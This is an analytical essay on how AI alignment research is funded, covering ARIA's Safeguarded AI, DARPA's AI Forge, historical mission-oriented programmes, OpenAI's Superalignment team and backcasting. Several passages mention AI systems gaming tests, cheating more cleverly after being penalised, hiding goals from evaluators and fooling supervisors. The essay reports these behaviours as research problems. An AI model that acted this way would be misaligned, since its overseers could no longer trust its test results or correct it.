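Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop the competition immediately. Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

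Ammann says the pace of AI progress led ARIA to move the £18 million into the tools. Ammann adds that countries had become less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper system, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

ARIA also dropped the planned second round of funding for industrial applications, for a related reason. It had originally wanted to show a way of deploying AI that was much safer than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA says AI progress has proved false. The teams from the first round could finish their projects, and ARIA said it was considering extending a few.

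Dalrymple then became a technical adviser and Ammann succeeded him. ARIA says she had effectively been running the programme alongside him. Existing contracts for the tools did not change. The handover came less than two years into the programme, just as the plan was being rewritten, which was early even for the ARPA model.

### What the change of plan says about the model

The cancellation is good evidence that an ARPA-style agency can change course quickly, because four people made the decision in a few conversations. A funder with a selection committee and fixed rules might well have finished the competition and given the money to the least bad applicant.

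Dalrymple admits that it had not occurred to him that he could stop so close to the deadline. He already expected to pick nobody, but without the technology officer's question he would probably have gone on to read all the applications. A programme manager's power to cancel things is not much use if the manager forgets about it. The late decision also wasted applicants' work, since some teams had presumably done most of their bids. If an agency often cancels this late, good researchers will stop applying.

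It is harder to say whether ARIA was right to leave the machine learning to AI companies. ARIA only starts programmes that it thinks nobody else is likely to carry out, and by that standard the decision makes sense. Ammann's thesis cites two 2025 papers on AI systems trained to write formal proofs, one of them at the level of the mathematics Olympiad, so other groups were clearly working on it. Her most striking example is that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics tools, a job that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. This is weaker support, because being able to write software doesn't guarantee being able to prove it correct. Ammann lists how much AI can speed up formal proof among the questions that ARIA has not settled.

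The argument against long plans is that the original assumptions failed quickly. ARIA had assumed that someone would have to pay for specialised AI systems, that companies might keep high-risk AI off the open market, and that countries might agree on gatekeepers. All three were guesses about what people outside the programme would do. Safeguarded AI's machine learning plan became obsolete about 18 months into the programme. An ARPA-E manager may take that long to choose what to fund.

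However, the longest-term part of the programme survived. ARIA put more money into mathematical theory and tools, which will take longer to produce results than fine-tuning a model. The fairly narrow lesson is that a plan for AI safety research is fragile when it depends on a forecast of what AI companies will be able to do or will choose to release, and less fragile when the work would be useful across a wide range of forecasts. A proof checker, for example, is useful whether the AI that writes the proofs comes from a university or from OpenAI, and it becomes more useful as the AI gets better.

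### The new plan and the helicopter

Under the new thesis, the programme has two areas, tools and applications, and runs until the end of 2027. The work on tools has four parts:

- Theorists are looking for a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the 1970 theory behind modern databases.
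- Engineers are redesigning proof software, which was made for human users, so that many AI agents can work on one large proof at the same time. The shared database would accept a theorem only if it came with a valid proof.
- Others are studying how people can steer and check this work. As AI takes over the proofs, human errors in the specifications become the main thing that can go wrong.
- The last part is about who should decide what counts as an acceptable risk, and how to combine the views of people who disagree.

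Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, but many of their connections now go over the internet, where attackers can reach them. Engineers normally test a firewall by sending it a lot of traffic and seeing what gets through. A proof would cover every possible message, including those no tester thought of.

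Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the tools, which are open source. A model can learn to pass tests by cheating, for example by writing code that works only on the tested cases. A proof checker is much harder to cheat, because the proof has to hold for every case. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win". But training on the tools would also make the models better at formal reasoning, so ARIA would be helping to advance the capabilities whose rapid progress had just upset its plans.

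ARIA's main reason for thinking this can work is an earlier DARPA programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its researchers wrote software for military vehicles and proved mathematically that important parts of it were correct. One of those parts was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that everything else depends on. Expert attackers then spent a long time trying to break into the finished systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that the verified parts withstood the attacks.

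The HACMS evidence is about as good as evidence gets in this field, because the attackers were trying to make the software fail and could have succeeded. But proofs have historically become much harder to write as software gets larger, and ARIA is betting that AI will remove that obstacle. The evidence also comes from an interested party, since Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS at DARPA, is now ARIA's chief executive. She had not yet taken up the job when ARIA cancelled the competition.

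The success of HACMS would be hard to repeat in alignment because a proof needs a specification. The HACMS engineers could write down what a secure helicopter must never do, but nobody can yet write a specification for "does what its users intend".

In 2026, ARIA invited proposals for verified cybersecurity, due 1 July. One track was for teams that build and verify critical software, and the other was for teams that try to break it. HACMS tested its software the same way. This design also separates the people who set the test from the people who take it, which hidden-goal audits often fail to do.

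### AI Forge and its driving questions

AI Forge began when the White House, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, told DARPA to lead a programme with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The plan also set the programme's three topics: interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (how well a system withstands deliberate attacks). DARPA had already worked on interpretability in its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2016 to 2021.

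In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met at a workshop to agree on the most important problems. DARPA published the resulting report, *AI Forge*, on 1 June. It lists fifteen challenges, five for each of three topics. The launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), named Matthew Marge as programme manager. Of the three topics, control is the closest to alignment, since DARPA defines it as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent".

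Each AI Forge challenge has a "driving question", where an ARPA-E programme would usually have a numerical target, like the cost target in GRIDS. The question for the first interpretability challenge is how to turn recent academic methods into tools that let operators accurately predict what a model will do. It doesn't specify the accuracy required or the models covered. A GRIDS-style target might be to predict nine out of ten failures in a model that another team built, with no more than one false alarm in a hundred.

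DARPA has a reasonable excuse for posing questions instead of setting numerical targets, because nobody has agreed on how to measure most of these things. Two of the fifteen challenges are to create credible measures of robustness and to design tests that predict how an AI agent will behave in real use. If DARPA had picked a number in June, it might have sent everyone after a bad proxy, as happened with sparse autoencoders and reconstruction error. But a project is hard to manage with only a question to go on, because a manager can't tell which of two teams is closer to the goal, and a team can work in good faith for a year and leave the question as open as before.

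Some AI systems keep learning from new data after people start using them, which gives attackers a way to corrupt them slowly. Whether the benefits justify this risk is disputed, but the report simply states DARPA's position that for the military they do, and asks researchers to make such systems secure. Someone mainly worried about AI safety might have asked whether to build them at all. A defence agency has military missions to support, which makes the question easier to settle, though not necessarily in the way an alignment researcher would choose.

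### How AI Forge chooses projects

Only American universities and military academies can lead AI Forge projects, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first call for interested institutions. GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, explains the selection process in *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one five-page summary per round, on a single challenge. Riverside Research administers the process, but a Governing Council chooses which teams may present at a "Pitch Day" and which of those get funding. Winners have twelve months to do the work and then demonstrate their results to the council.

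*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026) puts the cost of projects at between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The first round had a limit of $1.5 million per project. A release from the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, lists AI Forge with a figure of $40 million (*Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, The St Kitts Nevis Observer). If that is the whole budget, it would pay for about 26 projects at the first-round limit.

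The rule of one submission per university may do more harm than it seems to. The ARPA model is supposed to rescue proposals that divide reviewers, but these are the most likely to lose the university's internal contest before anyone at DARPA sees them.

The first round had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. GovSignals' site showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

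DARPA had promised to revise the challenges every six months, and the second version is already out. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges under four topics, where the first version had fifteen under three. The new topic, assurance, covers how to check scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts, and how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The second version also adds a challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research and development on their own. GovSignals said the next schedule would appear on 23 October.

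These revisions are a sensible response to the problem ARIA ran into, since no guess about the future of AI has to hold for more than six months. But a twelve-month project will normally outlast the list of challenges it was meant to answer, and universities that lost in the first round can reapply only if their idea fits the new list. A researcher who needs three years to develop a theory would have to win several rounds in a row while the questions change.

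### How closely the two programmes follow the ARPA model

The first four rows of this table are the elements Azoulay and colleagues found at DARPA and ARPA-E, and the last three are their conditions for using the model. The scores are judgements based on what the agencies have published.

| | Safeguarded AI | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible organisation | Yes. ARIA ended an £18 million competition after a few conversations | Partly. DARPA has flexible powers, but it shares the programme with two other agencies |
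| Managers design the programme | Yes. Dalrymple launched it and Ammann rewrote the thesis | Partly. The White House chose the topics and a workshop agreed on the challenges |
| Managers choose the projects | Mostly. The director's judgement of the field ended the competition | No. A Governing Council chooses |
| Active management of projects | Yes for the programme as a whole, unclear for single projects | Too early to tell. Each project ends with a demonstration |
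| Mission with measurable goals | Partly. A proof is valid or it isn't, but there is no overall number | No. It has driving questions |
| Technology at an early stage | Yes for proofs about large systems | Yes. DARPA describes some of the methods as academic proofs of concept |
| Obstacles between ideas and users | Yes. Proofs are expensive, and a regulator has to be willing to rely on them | Probably. DARPA says that companies neglect the work because it does not pay quickly |

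Safeguarded AI follows the ARPA model much more closely than AI Forge does, even though AI Forge belongs to DARPA, the agency that invented the model. The biggest difference is that in AI Forge, the White House, the workshop and the council make the decisions that an ARPA programme manager would normally make, although Marge has that title. This may be deliberate, because the programme is also meant to get companies, universities and government agencies to work together, and people cooperate more readily on a list they helped to write. But if Azoulay and colleagues are right that the four elements work only in combination, there is little reason to expect AI Forge to repeat DARPA's earlier successes.

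The condition about obstacles also works differently in AI than in energy. ARPA-E's start-ups have to compete with established companies, but in AI Forge those companies are partners. They supply advanced models and computing power, and DARPA hopes they will later invest in the research themselves. They could adopt a good interpretability tool quickly. The harder problem may be persuading them to use one when it slows down a product and brings in no money.

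Neither programme has found a measurable goal for alignment itself. ARIA came closest, but only by switching to cybersecurity, which offers a clear test. A verified firewall either survives an attack or it doesn't, whereas nobody could have said how close the world was to agreeing on gatekeepers. Most of the programme now protects people from the effects of advanced AI and does little to make AI systems pursue what their users intend. Ammann's thesis treats alignment as something to monitor from outside, and lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

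## When does mission-oriented research succeed?

Some people think AI safety needs a much bigger effort than an ARPA-style programme, usually a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme. Both were mission-oriented research, which a government organises and funds to reach a stated public goal. The famous successes had a goal that engineers could recognise when they reached it, and an organisation ready to use the result. Missions without these have mostly fallen short, though some produced valuable knowledge.

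### An end point and a customer

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo landed people on the Moon in 1969. In *Public R&D and social challenges*, Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) think both are the wrong models for problems such as climate change or disease, even though people who want governments to spend more on these problems often cite the two projects.

| | Manhattan Project and Apollo | Most of today's social challenges |
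|---|---|---|
| Aim | One technological capability, after which the programme ends | Many technologies that people improve over decades |
| Who uses the result | The government agency that paid for it | Firms, households and governments, many of which paid little or nothing |
| Rivals | None already in use | Established technologies with powerful economic interests behind them |
| Money | All federal | Public and private |

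Mission-oriented research is more likely to succeed when the agency that funds a technology also uses it, because the agency knows what it needs and doesn't have to be persuaded to adopt the result. NASA, for example, flew the rockets it paid for. A cleaner heating system, by contrast, helps the climate only if millions of households install it, and gas boiler makers don't want them to.

The end point matters because managers can use it to decide what to build and when to stop. Apollo flew its last mission to the Moon in December 1972, three and a half years after the first landing. Work on disease or climate has no such end point, so Foray and colleagues recommend stable, long-term support for many competing technologies and policies that encourage people to adopt them. They blame some of the weakness of American energy research on changing goals and budgets. Nelson had asked since the 1970s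 why a country that could reach the Moon could not fix its inner-city schools, and he and Daniel Sarewitz later proposed rules for telling which problems a technology can solve.

### Mazzucato and her critics

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, thinks governments can use missions to steer whole economies. *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policy*, her report for the RSA, a British charity, describes a mission as a way of turning a grand challenge into concrete problems that many industries can work on. Her examples include Apollo and the Energiewende, Germany's move to renewable energy. Her *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (2018) argues that missions need different policy tools. Economists usually justify government action as a way to fix failing markets, but a mission may also have to help create a market. For instance, a government could promise to buy the first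 clean steel before anyone makes it. The European Union has adopted the idea, and one of its missions is to make 100 cities climate-neutral by 2030.

Foray and colleagues partly agree with this. They find that strong demand from users has often helped missions succeed, and that governments sometimes created that demand. But Apollo is a poor guide to steering an economy, because NASA did not need the public to change what it bought or how it lived. The Energiewende depends on such changes, so it is a better example, but it is also much slower and more contested.

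*Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024) opposes large government missions, arguing that modern economies depend on many people trying things separately and on a process that weeds out what doesn't work. It recommends that governments set fair rules for entrepreneurs instead. The argument draws on public choice, the study of how politicians and officials respond to their own incentives. Foray and colleagues support well-designed missions, but they warn that when established users or firms dominate a programme, it tends to fund small improvements to what they already have. They give the example of American farmers, who have a lot of influence over publicly funded agricultural research.

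The critics are weaker on evidence. *Seven reasons why mission-oriented innovation policies seldom work in practice* (2024) points out that few academic studies have examined how, when and why missions fail. That is a fair complaint, but it makes the "seldom" in the title hard to support. The critics' alternative also does little about firms' tendency to underfund research. Their best point is that officials have to know what to aim for. The most successful missions partly avoided this problem by funding several approaches and choosing among them late.

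### Several bets at once

In 1942, the scientists planning the atomic bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Nobody had separated it in bulk. They could spin uranium gas in centrifuges, push it through porous barriers, or bend beams of charged uranium with magnets, which sends the lighter atoms along a slightly tighter curve. They could also make a different bomb material, plutonium, in a nuclear reactor. They dropped the centrifuges by the end of the year and pursued all the other methods, building factories around processes that had barely worked in a laboratory. The barrier plant and the magnet plant cost about $500 million each, together roughly half of the project's spending through the end of 1945.

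Neither plant could enrich enough uranium in time on its own. In 1944, the project added a much cheaper plant that relied on how uranium drifts through a liquid with a hot side and a cold side. The three methods had started as competitors, but engineers found they worked best in sequence, with each plant passing slightly richer uranium to the next. By July 1945, they had enough for one bomb.

The project hedged on the bomb's design too. The simplest design fires one piece of material into another, like a shell from a gun. In 1944, tests showed that plutonium from the project's reactors would start its chain reaction too early for this to work. A small group at the Los Alamos laboratory had been studying how to squeeze plutonium with explosives instead, and within weeks the director reorganised the laboratory around their idea. The Nagasaki bomb used it. (Success here means only that the project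 reached its goal. The two bombs killed well over 100,000 people.)

In *Crisis Innovation* (2022), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat recall that scientists and policymakers often invoked the Manhattan Project early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The closest American equivalent was Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020 and aimed to supply 300 million doses of vaccine, the first of them by January 2021.

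Operation Warp Speed backed six COVID-19 vaccines, two of each of three types. One type used messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus. Another used a harmless virus to carry similar instructions, and the third contained ready-made viral protein. The government also paid for large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished, so it could have been left with large stocks of unusable doses if a vaccine failed. Cost estimates through the end of 2020 range from about $12 billion to $18 billion, depending on what one counts.

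Both messenger RNA vaccines received emergency authorisation in the United States in December 2020, eleven months after scientists in China published the virus's genome. One of the carrier-virus vaccines followed in February 2021. One protein vaccine became available to Americans in mid-2022, and the other two candidates were never authorised there. Before the pandemic, protein vaccines had the longest record of the three types and regulators had never approved a messenger RNA vaccine, so a government that had to pick one type in advance could easily have picked the wrong one.

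Warp Speed may not deserve all the credit. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took no government money for development, only an advance order worth nearly $2 billion, so it might have succeeded without the operation. Warp Speed was also better at producing vaccines than at getting people vaccinated. It aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December and reached about 3 million. Vaccination depended on states, pharmacies and members of the public, who were much more like the scattered users Foray and colleagues describe than like a single customer.

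Gross and Sampat, in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, point out that research in a crisis puts speed, coordination and redundancy ahead of the usual goals, which makes it reasonable to fund several attempts at the same result. Economists made the general case for parallel attempts long ago. But funding several attempts and choosing among them later helps only if somebody can tell which one has worked. Manhattan Project engineers could measure how much uranium-235 each plant produced, and doctors running the vaccine trials could count who fell ill.

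### The War on Cancer

In January 1971, President Nixon asked for the kind of effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. Campaigners led by Mary Lasker, a wealthy health activist, had already lobbied him with a newspaper advertisement headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer", which suggested doing so by the country's 200th birthday in 1976.

The campaigners wanted a separate cancer agency modelled on NASA. Congress instead kept the National Cancer Institute inside the NIH but let it send its budget request straight to the president. The National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed that December, also provided for new cancer centres, and the institute's budget more than tripled in five years.

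Many biologists objected that nobody knew what turned a normal cell cancerous. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared the plan to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws. Others feared that a separate agency would cut cancer research off from the general biology most likely to explain the disease.

Foray and colleagues describe a long-running quarrel at the NIH over how narrowly to target research. Members of Congress and groups that lobby on particular diseases tend to want money aimed narrowly at treatments, while many leading biomedical scientists say it is nearly impossible to find a cure without first understanding the disease. Drug companies have sided with the scientists, partly because they don't want the NIH developing cures that compete with their own.

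The most tightly planned part of the effort, the Virus Cancer Program, had begun under another name in 1964. Its managers borrowed a planning method from weapons and space engineering and drew flow charts of the steps from finding a human cancer virus to making a vaccine against it. The plan made sense if viruses caused most human cancer, and scientists already knew of viruses that caused leukaemia in mice and tumours in chickens.

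The programme spent several hundred million dollars and found no virus behind most common human cancers, because viruses do not cause most of them. In 1974, a review committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder criticised the programme for giving contracts to too small a group and for directing research more tightly than existing knowledge justified.

Viruses do cause roughly a tenth of cancers worldwide, including nearly all cervical cancer. The programme was designed to find a cancer virus and make a vaccine against it, but it missed its best opportunity, which was cervical cancer. It concentrated on retroviruses, the family that causes cancer in mice and chickens, and scientists who suspected a virus in cervical cancer mostly blamed herpes. In the early 1980s, Harald zur Hausen, working in Germany, showed that the cause was human papillomavirus. A vaccine against it arrived in 2006.

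The programme still produced useful research. In 1969, two of its leading scientists, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, proposed that all cells inherit cancer genes from ancient viruses. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, whose laboratory the programme partly funded, found in 1976 that the cancer gene in a chicken virus was instead a copy of a normal chicken gene, which the virus had picked up. Biologists now trace most cancers to damage in a cell's own genes. Gleevec, a leukaemia drug that defenders of curiosity-driven research often cite, blocks the product of a gene that scientists first identified in a mouse cancer virus. Years of practice at growing and detecting retroviruses also helped laboratories identify HIV within a few years of the first reports of AIDS.

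None of these results appeared on the flow charts. The results don't show that the programme was a good way to fund basic biology, since ordinary grants might have produced as much for less money. The American cancer death rate kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, in large part because fewer people smoke.

### What wartime research left behind

The Second World War offers better evidence on the lasting effects of missions. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) points out that the Manhattan Project was only one of dozens of programmes that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) started. Vannevar Bush, the best-known advocate of undirected science, ran the OSRD and spent the war directing applied research on radar, penicillin and rockets.

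Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected all of the OSRD's contracts, more than 2,200 of them, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. They grouped American patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, and compared clusters by the share of their wartime patents that the OSRD had funded. Before 1940, patenting grew at about the same rate whether or not a cluster later got much OSRD money. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding. In the Massachusetts county that housed the main radar laboratory, electronics patenting in 1960 was ten times its pre-war level.

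Gross and Sampat think it unlikely that the OSRD picked fields and places that were about to grow anyway, because it chose projects for their immediate military use and gave little thought to commercial promise. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because rockets looked like a weapon for a later war. Gross and Sampat also found that neither later government funding in the same places nor patents by the wartime contractors themselves explain the growth. Companies and inventors seem to have gathered around the wartime research and then built on each other's work.

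The gains came entirely from the 5 percent of counties that were already the most inventive. Patenting fell in lightly funded clusters, so some of the growth elsewhere may have been invention that relocated. A comparison with other countries suggests that relocation doesn't explain all of the growth. In the most heavily funded fields, patenting grew over 50 percent more in the United States after the war than in Britain and France. Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying the result today, because the research system is now much larger and more global.

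The OSRD's medical research had mixed results during the war but large effects afterwards. According to the NBER summary *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*, the amount of research on subjects that were new when the OSRD funded them was still about 60 percent higher decades later, compared with just below 20 percent for existing subjects. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, treat this as evidence against the linear model, since research aimed at a practical use made the basic science grow.

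This is some encouragement for people who want to fund missions, but an AI megaproject would also have by-products, probably including more capable AI systems.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

The closest thing so far to a Manhattan Project for alignment was OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023 and led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research. The team aimed, within four years, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

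The plan was to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run many copies of it. This required a way to train such a system when people could not check all its work, ways to verify that the training had succeeded, and a stress test in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

The team's best-known experiment was on the first of these problems. As a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves, the researchers trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a much smaller model, at about the level of GPT-2. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own answers, it did about as well on language tasks as a model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. That was better than the small model but short of GPT-4's full ability, and the method worked much worse at predicting which answers people prefer.

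In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Unnamed people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. Relations were already strained because Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November.

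OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months, which is too short to tell whether its plan would have worked. On paper, the plan met Foray and colleagues' description of a good mission better than most proposals do, because the company paying for the research would also have used it. But the company wanted other things more. The US Army had no product that competed with the bomb for uranium, whereas every processor OpenAI gave to alignment was one it could not use to train or sell a model. OpenAI's public promise of processors also protected the team less than a budget controlled by somebody else would have, particularly because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

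### Who would be the customer for an alignment megaproject?

In Salon's *Why we need a "Manhattan Project" for A.I. safety* (2023), a sociologist argued for a public version. He wanted governments to fund a "San Francisco Project" that would bring the brightest minds together to work out how to build safe AI before AI could match people at any cognitive task. He considered this urgent because "none of us have any idea how to align an AI with social values". But Spiegelman had treated the same kind of ignorance as a reason not to start a mission-oriented project.

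Researchers have learned a good deal since 2023, but some leading ones still sound much as they did then. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the field does not yet have a plan for superintelligence (quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

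The Manhattan Project also began with large gaps in knowledge, as defenders of a megaproject can point out. Physicists did not achieve a controlled chain reaction until December 1942, months after the Army had taken over. But they knew what a bomb had to do and could calculate roughly how much material it needed, whereas alignment has no agreed end point. A megaproject could fund several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did, but its managers would struggle to tell which one had worked, because a model with a hidden goal might also pass their tests.

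When nobody can tell which approach will work, funding many small projects makes more sense, and Britain is already trying this. Its AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which had over £27 million by February 2026 and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The research ranges from cryptography to economics, and most projects get between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million and gave a good reason for the variety. It wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working as AI systems grew, according to a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Christiano's Alignment Research Center is working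 on a theoretical backup plan for the same situation.

These sums are tiny compared with what governments spend on missions they favour. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Genesis Mission, an American programme led by the Energy Department that uses AI to speed up science, has over $5 billion for 278 projects, about 150 times as much as the Alignment Project has. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece in Townhall, urges the president to use the Genesis Mission to cure cancer before his term ends, and calls this "very doable". Lasker's campaigners also thought a cure was achievable, and set themselves a deadline of about six years. AI may well speed up cancer research, but trials will still have to wait for patients' tumours to respond or relapse.

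The biggest difference from the 1940s is who would use the results. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started the Manhattan Project, ran it and understood the science. Private companies build today's leading AI systems, so an alignment megaproject would have to hand its results to companies that had not asked for them. If a method made models safer but slower or more expensive, a company that adopted it would bear those drawbacks, while most of the benefit would go to everyone else.

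Some demand for AI safety research already exists. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported quickly growing demand for its research and testing, and changed from a non-profit project into a company partly to meet it. It has an obvious commercial interest in reporting such demand. Its first product monitors AI agents, which businesses can use today, but it is much less clear who would pay for a theory of how to align systems that do not exist yet.

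A government or industry body could create more demand by refusing to let developers release a model until they had shown it was safe. Drug regulators do something similar, which is the main reason companies pay for clinical trials. The Standard's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* describes one such plan, from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. He expects industry to provide most of the money.

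OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since begun work on a standards body based on the idea. Foray and colleagues' warning about capture applies here, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, has accused the big American developers of forming a cartel. Even so, a tester with the power to say no would probably do more for alignment research than a large laboratory whose results developers were free to ignore.

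In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest something similar for AI that automates its own development. They would have the government define in advance when this becomes dangerous, and then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. This would give companies a reason to do the safety research without putting anyone in charge of a megaproject. They aren't sure that slowing AI down would be worthwhile, so for now they recommend only preparing for it.

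Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, proposes a last-minute crash programme as a fallback. He prefers a global pause, ideally lasting decades, which would leave time for the slow, many-sided research that Foray and colleagues recommend. If governments cannot agree on one, he thinks the leading companies that take alignment seriously should stop together shortly before superintelligence and use their lead, perhaps two months or six, for alignment research with help from very advanced AI. He admits that this would be dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan if nobody can stop the race.

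Operation Warp Speed shows that a crash programme can work in under a year, but scientists had already been working on messenger RNA for decades and had learned from earlier coronavirus outbreaks which part of the virus to target. Similarly, a two-month lead would be far more useful to an AI company that already had several promising alignment methods and a trustworthy way to compare them.

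## What is backcasting, and can alignment be planned that way?

A crash programme depends on a plan, made in advance, for how to use the time. Backcasting, or working backward from a desired future, is one way to make that plan. The method grew out of arguments about energy in the 1970s, and planners have since applied it to food, transport and water. Some alignment researchers now do something close to it, usually without using the name.

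### From energy policy to a general method

Energy demand had grown quickly, so planners in the 1970s mostly projected more growth and planned large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, thought future demand depended mainly on decisions people were making at the time. He proposed starting from a desirable future, such as a society that uses little energy and gets it from renewable sources, and asking which policies would lead there. He called this "backwards-looking analysis". The Canadian researcher John Robinson gave the method its lasting name, backcasting, in *Energy backcasting* (1982).

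Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different futures were and what each would mean for society and the environment, not to produce blueprints, according to *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007). Quist gives a history of the method and follows up three projects that used it.

In 1996 the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued that forecasts rarely turn up solutions that break a trend, because they start from existing trends and people's sense of what is possible narrows the choice further. He thought backcasting was most useful when a problem is complex and persistent, solving it takes major change, current trends are part of the problem, markets ignore some of the harm, and there is enough time for very different alternatives to develop.

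Alignment meets the first four conditions for backcasting fairly well. Competition between AI companies is part of the problem, and the market does little to reward safer models. Alignment may not meet the condition on time. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed backcasting for changes over 20 to 100 years, and many alignment researchers expect to have much less time than that.

### The four steps

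A Dutch project called Novel Protein Foods, which began in 1993, shows how the method works.

1. Describe the desired end state. The project's vision, as Quist (2007) summarised it for students, was that by 2040 new protein foods would replace 40 percent of meat.
2. Compare it with the present. Existing meat substitutes did not appeal to most people, and the Dutch food industry had a lot invested in meat.
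3. Find the intermediate states. Before people would eat much less meat, companies would have to sell substitutes that people liked as much, and before that, researchers would have to learn how to make them from plants or other non-animal sources.
4. Derive actions for now, and decide who will take them. Thirty researchers from nine institutes worked on the project, with money from the government and companies.

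Quist found that practitioners had developed the third step, which gives the method its name, the least. They had many techniques for imagining a future in groups, but fewer for working back from it. In practice they also moved back and forth between the steps and revised the vision as they learned what it required.

Two Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, recommended making a forecast first and comparing it with the desired future. If current trends already lead there, backcasting is unnecessary. If they don't, ordinary models can still help estimate what each proposed measure would achieve.

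### Starting from a feared failure

Robinson noted in 1990 that people can also work backward from a future they want to avoid. Much alignment research starts this way. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists 13 feared problems and counts the research agendas that address each. It adapts a list that David Dalrymple, later the first director of Safeguarded AI, drew up in 2023.

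Three problems account for more than 60 percent of the entries: goals that don't carry over properly to new situations (29 agendas), AI systems that can fool the people supervising them (26), and the difficulty of specifying human values (24). An agenda may appear under more than one problem. No agenda addresses the worry that a plan for preventing catastrophe might be too complicated for people to check. This could mean that researchers have neglected the problem, or that few of them think it is a real problem. The site calls the list "noncanonical".

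People who disagree about what a good future looks like can often agree on what they fear, so a list of failures is easier to draw up than a vision. It also suggests experiments, since researchers can try to produce a failure on a small scale. But they can't tell from the list when they have done enough. A company could solve 12 of the 13 problems and still have an unsafe system, or solve each with a method that interferes with the others. A planner who starts from an end state has to ask whether the solutions work together. That planner still needs the list, though, because it's easy to describe a good outcome and leave out the things that would prevent it.

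### What became of three Dutch projects

*The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011) reports Quist's follow-up of three Dutch projects five to ten years after they ended, which included interviews with the people involved. Two of the projects, on meat substitutes and on rural land use, were part of a government programme on sustainable technology. The third, on how households could eat more sustainably, was part of an international research project.

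| | Meat substitutes | Rural land use | Household food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About €2 million | About €2 million | About €200,000 |
| People who took part | 100 to 150 | 100 to 150 | 40 to 50 |
| Visions of the future | One | One | Three |
| Protection from senior officials or managers | Yes | Yes | No |
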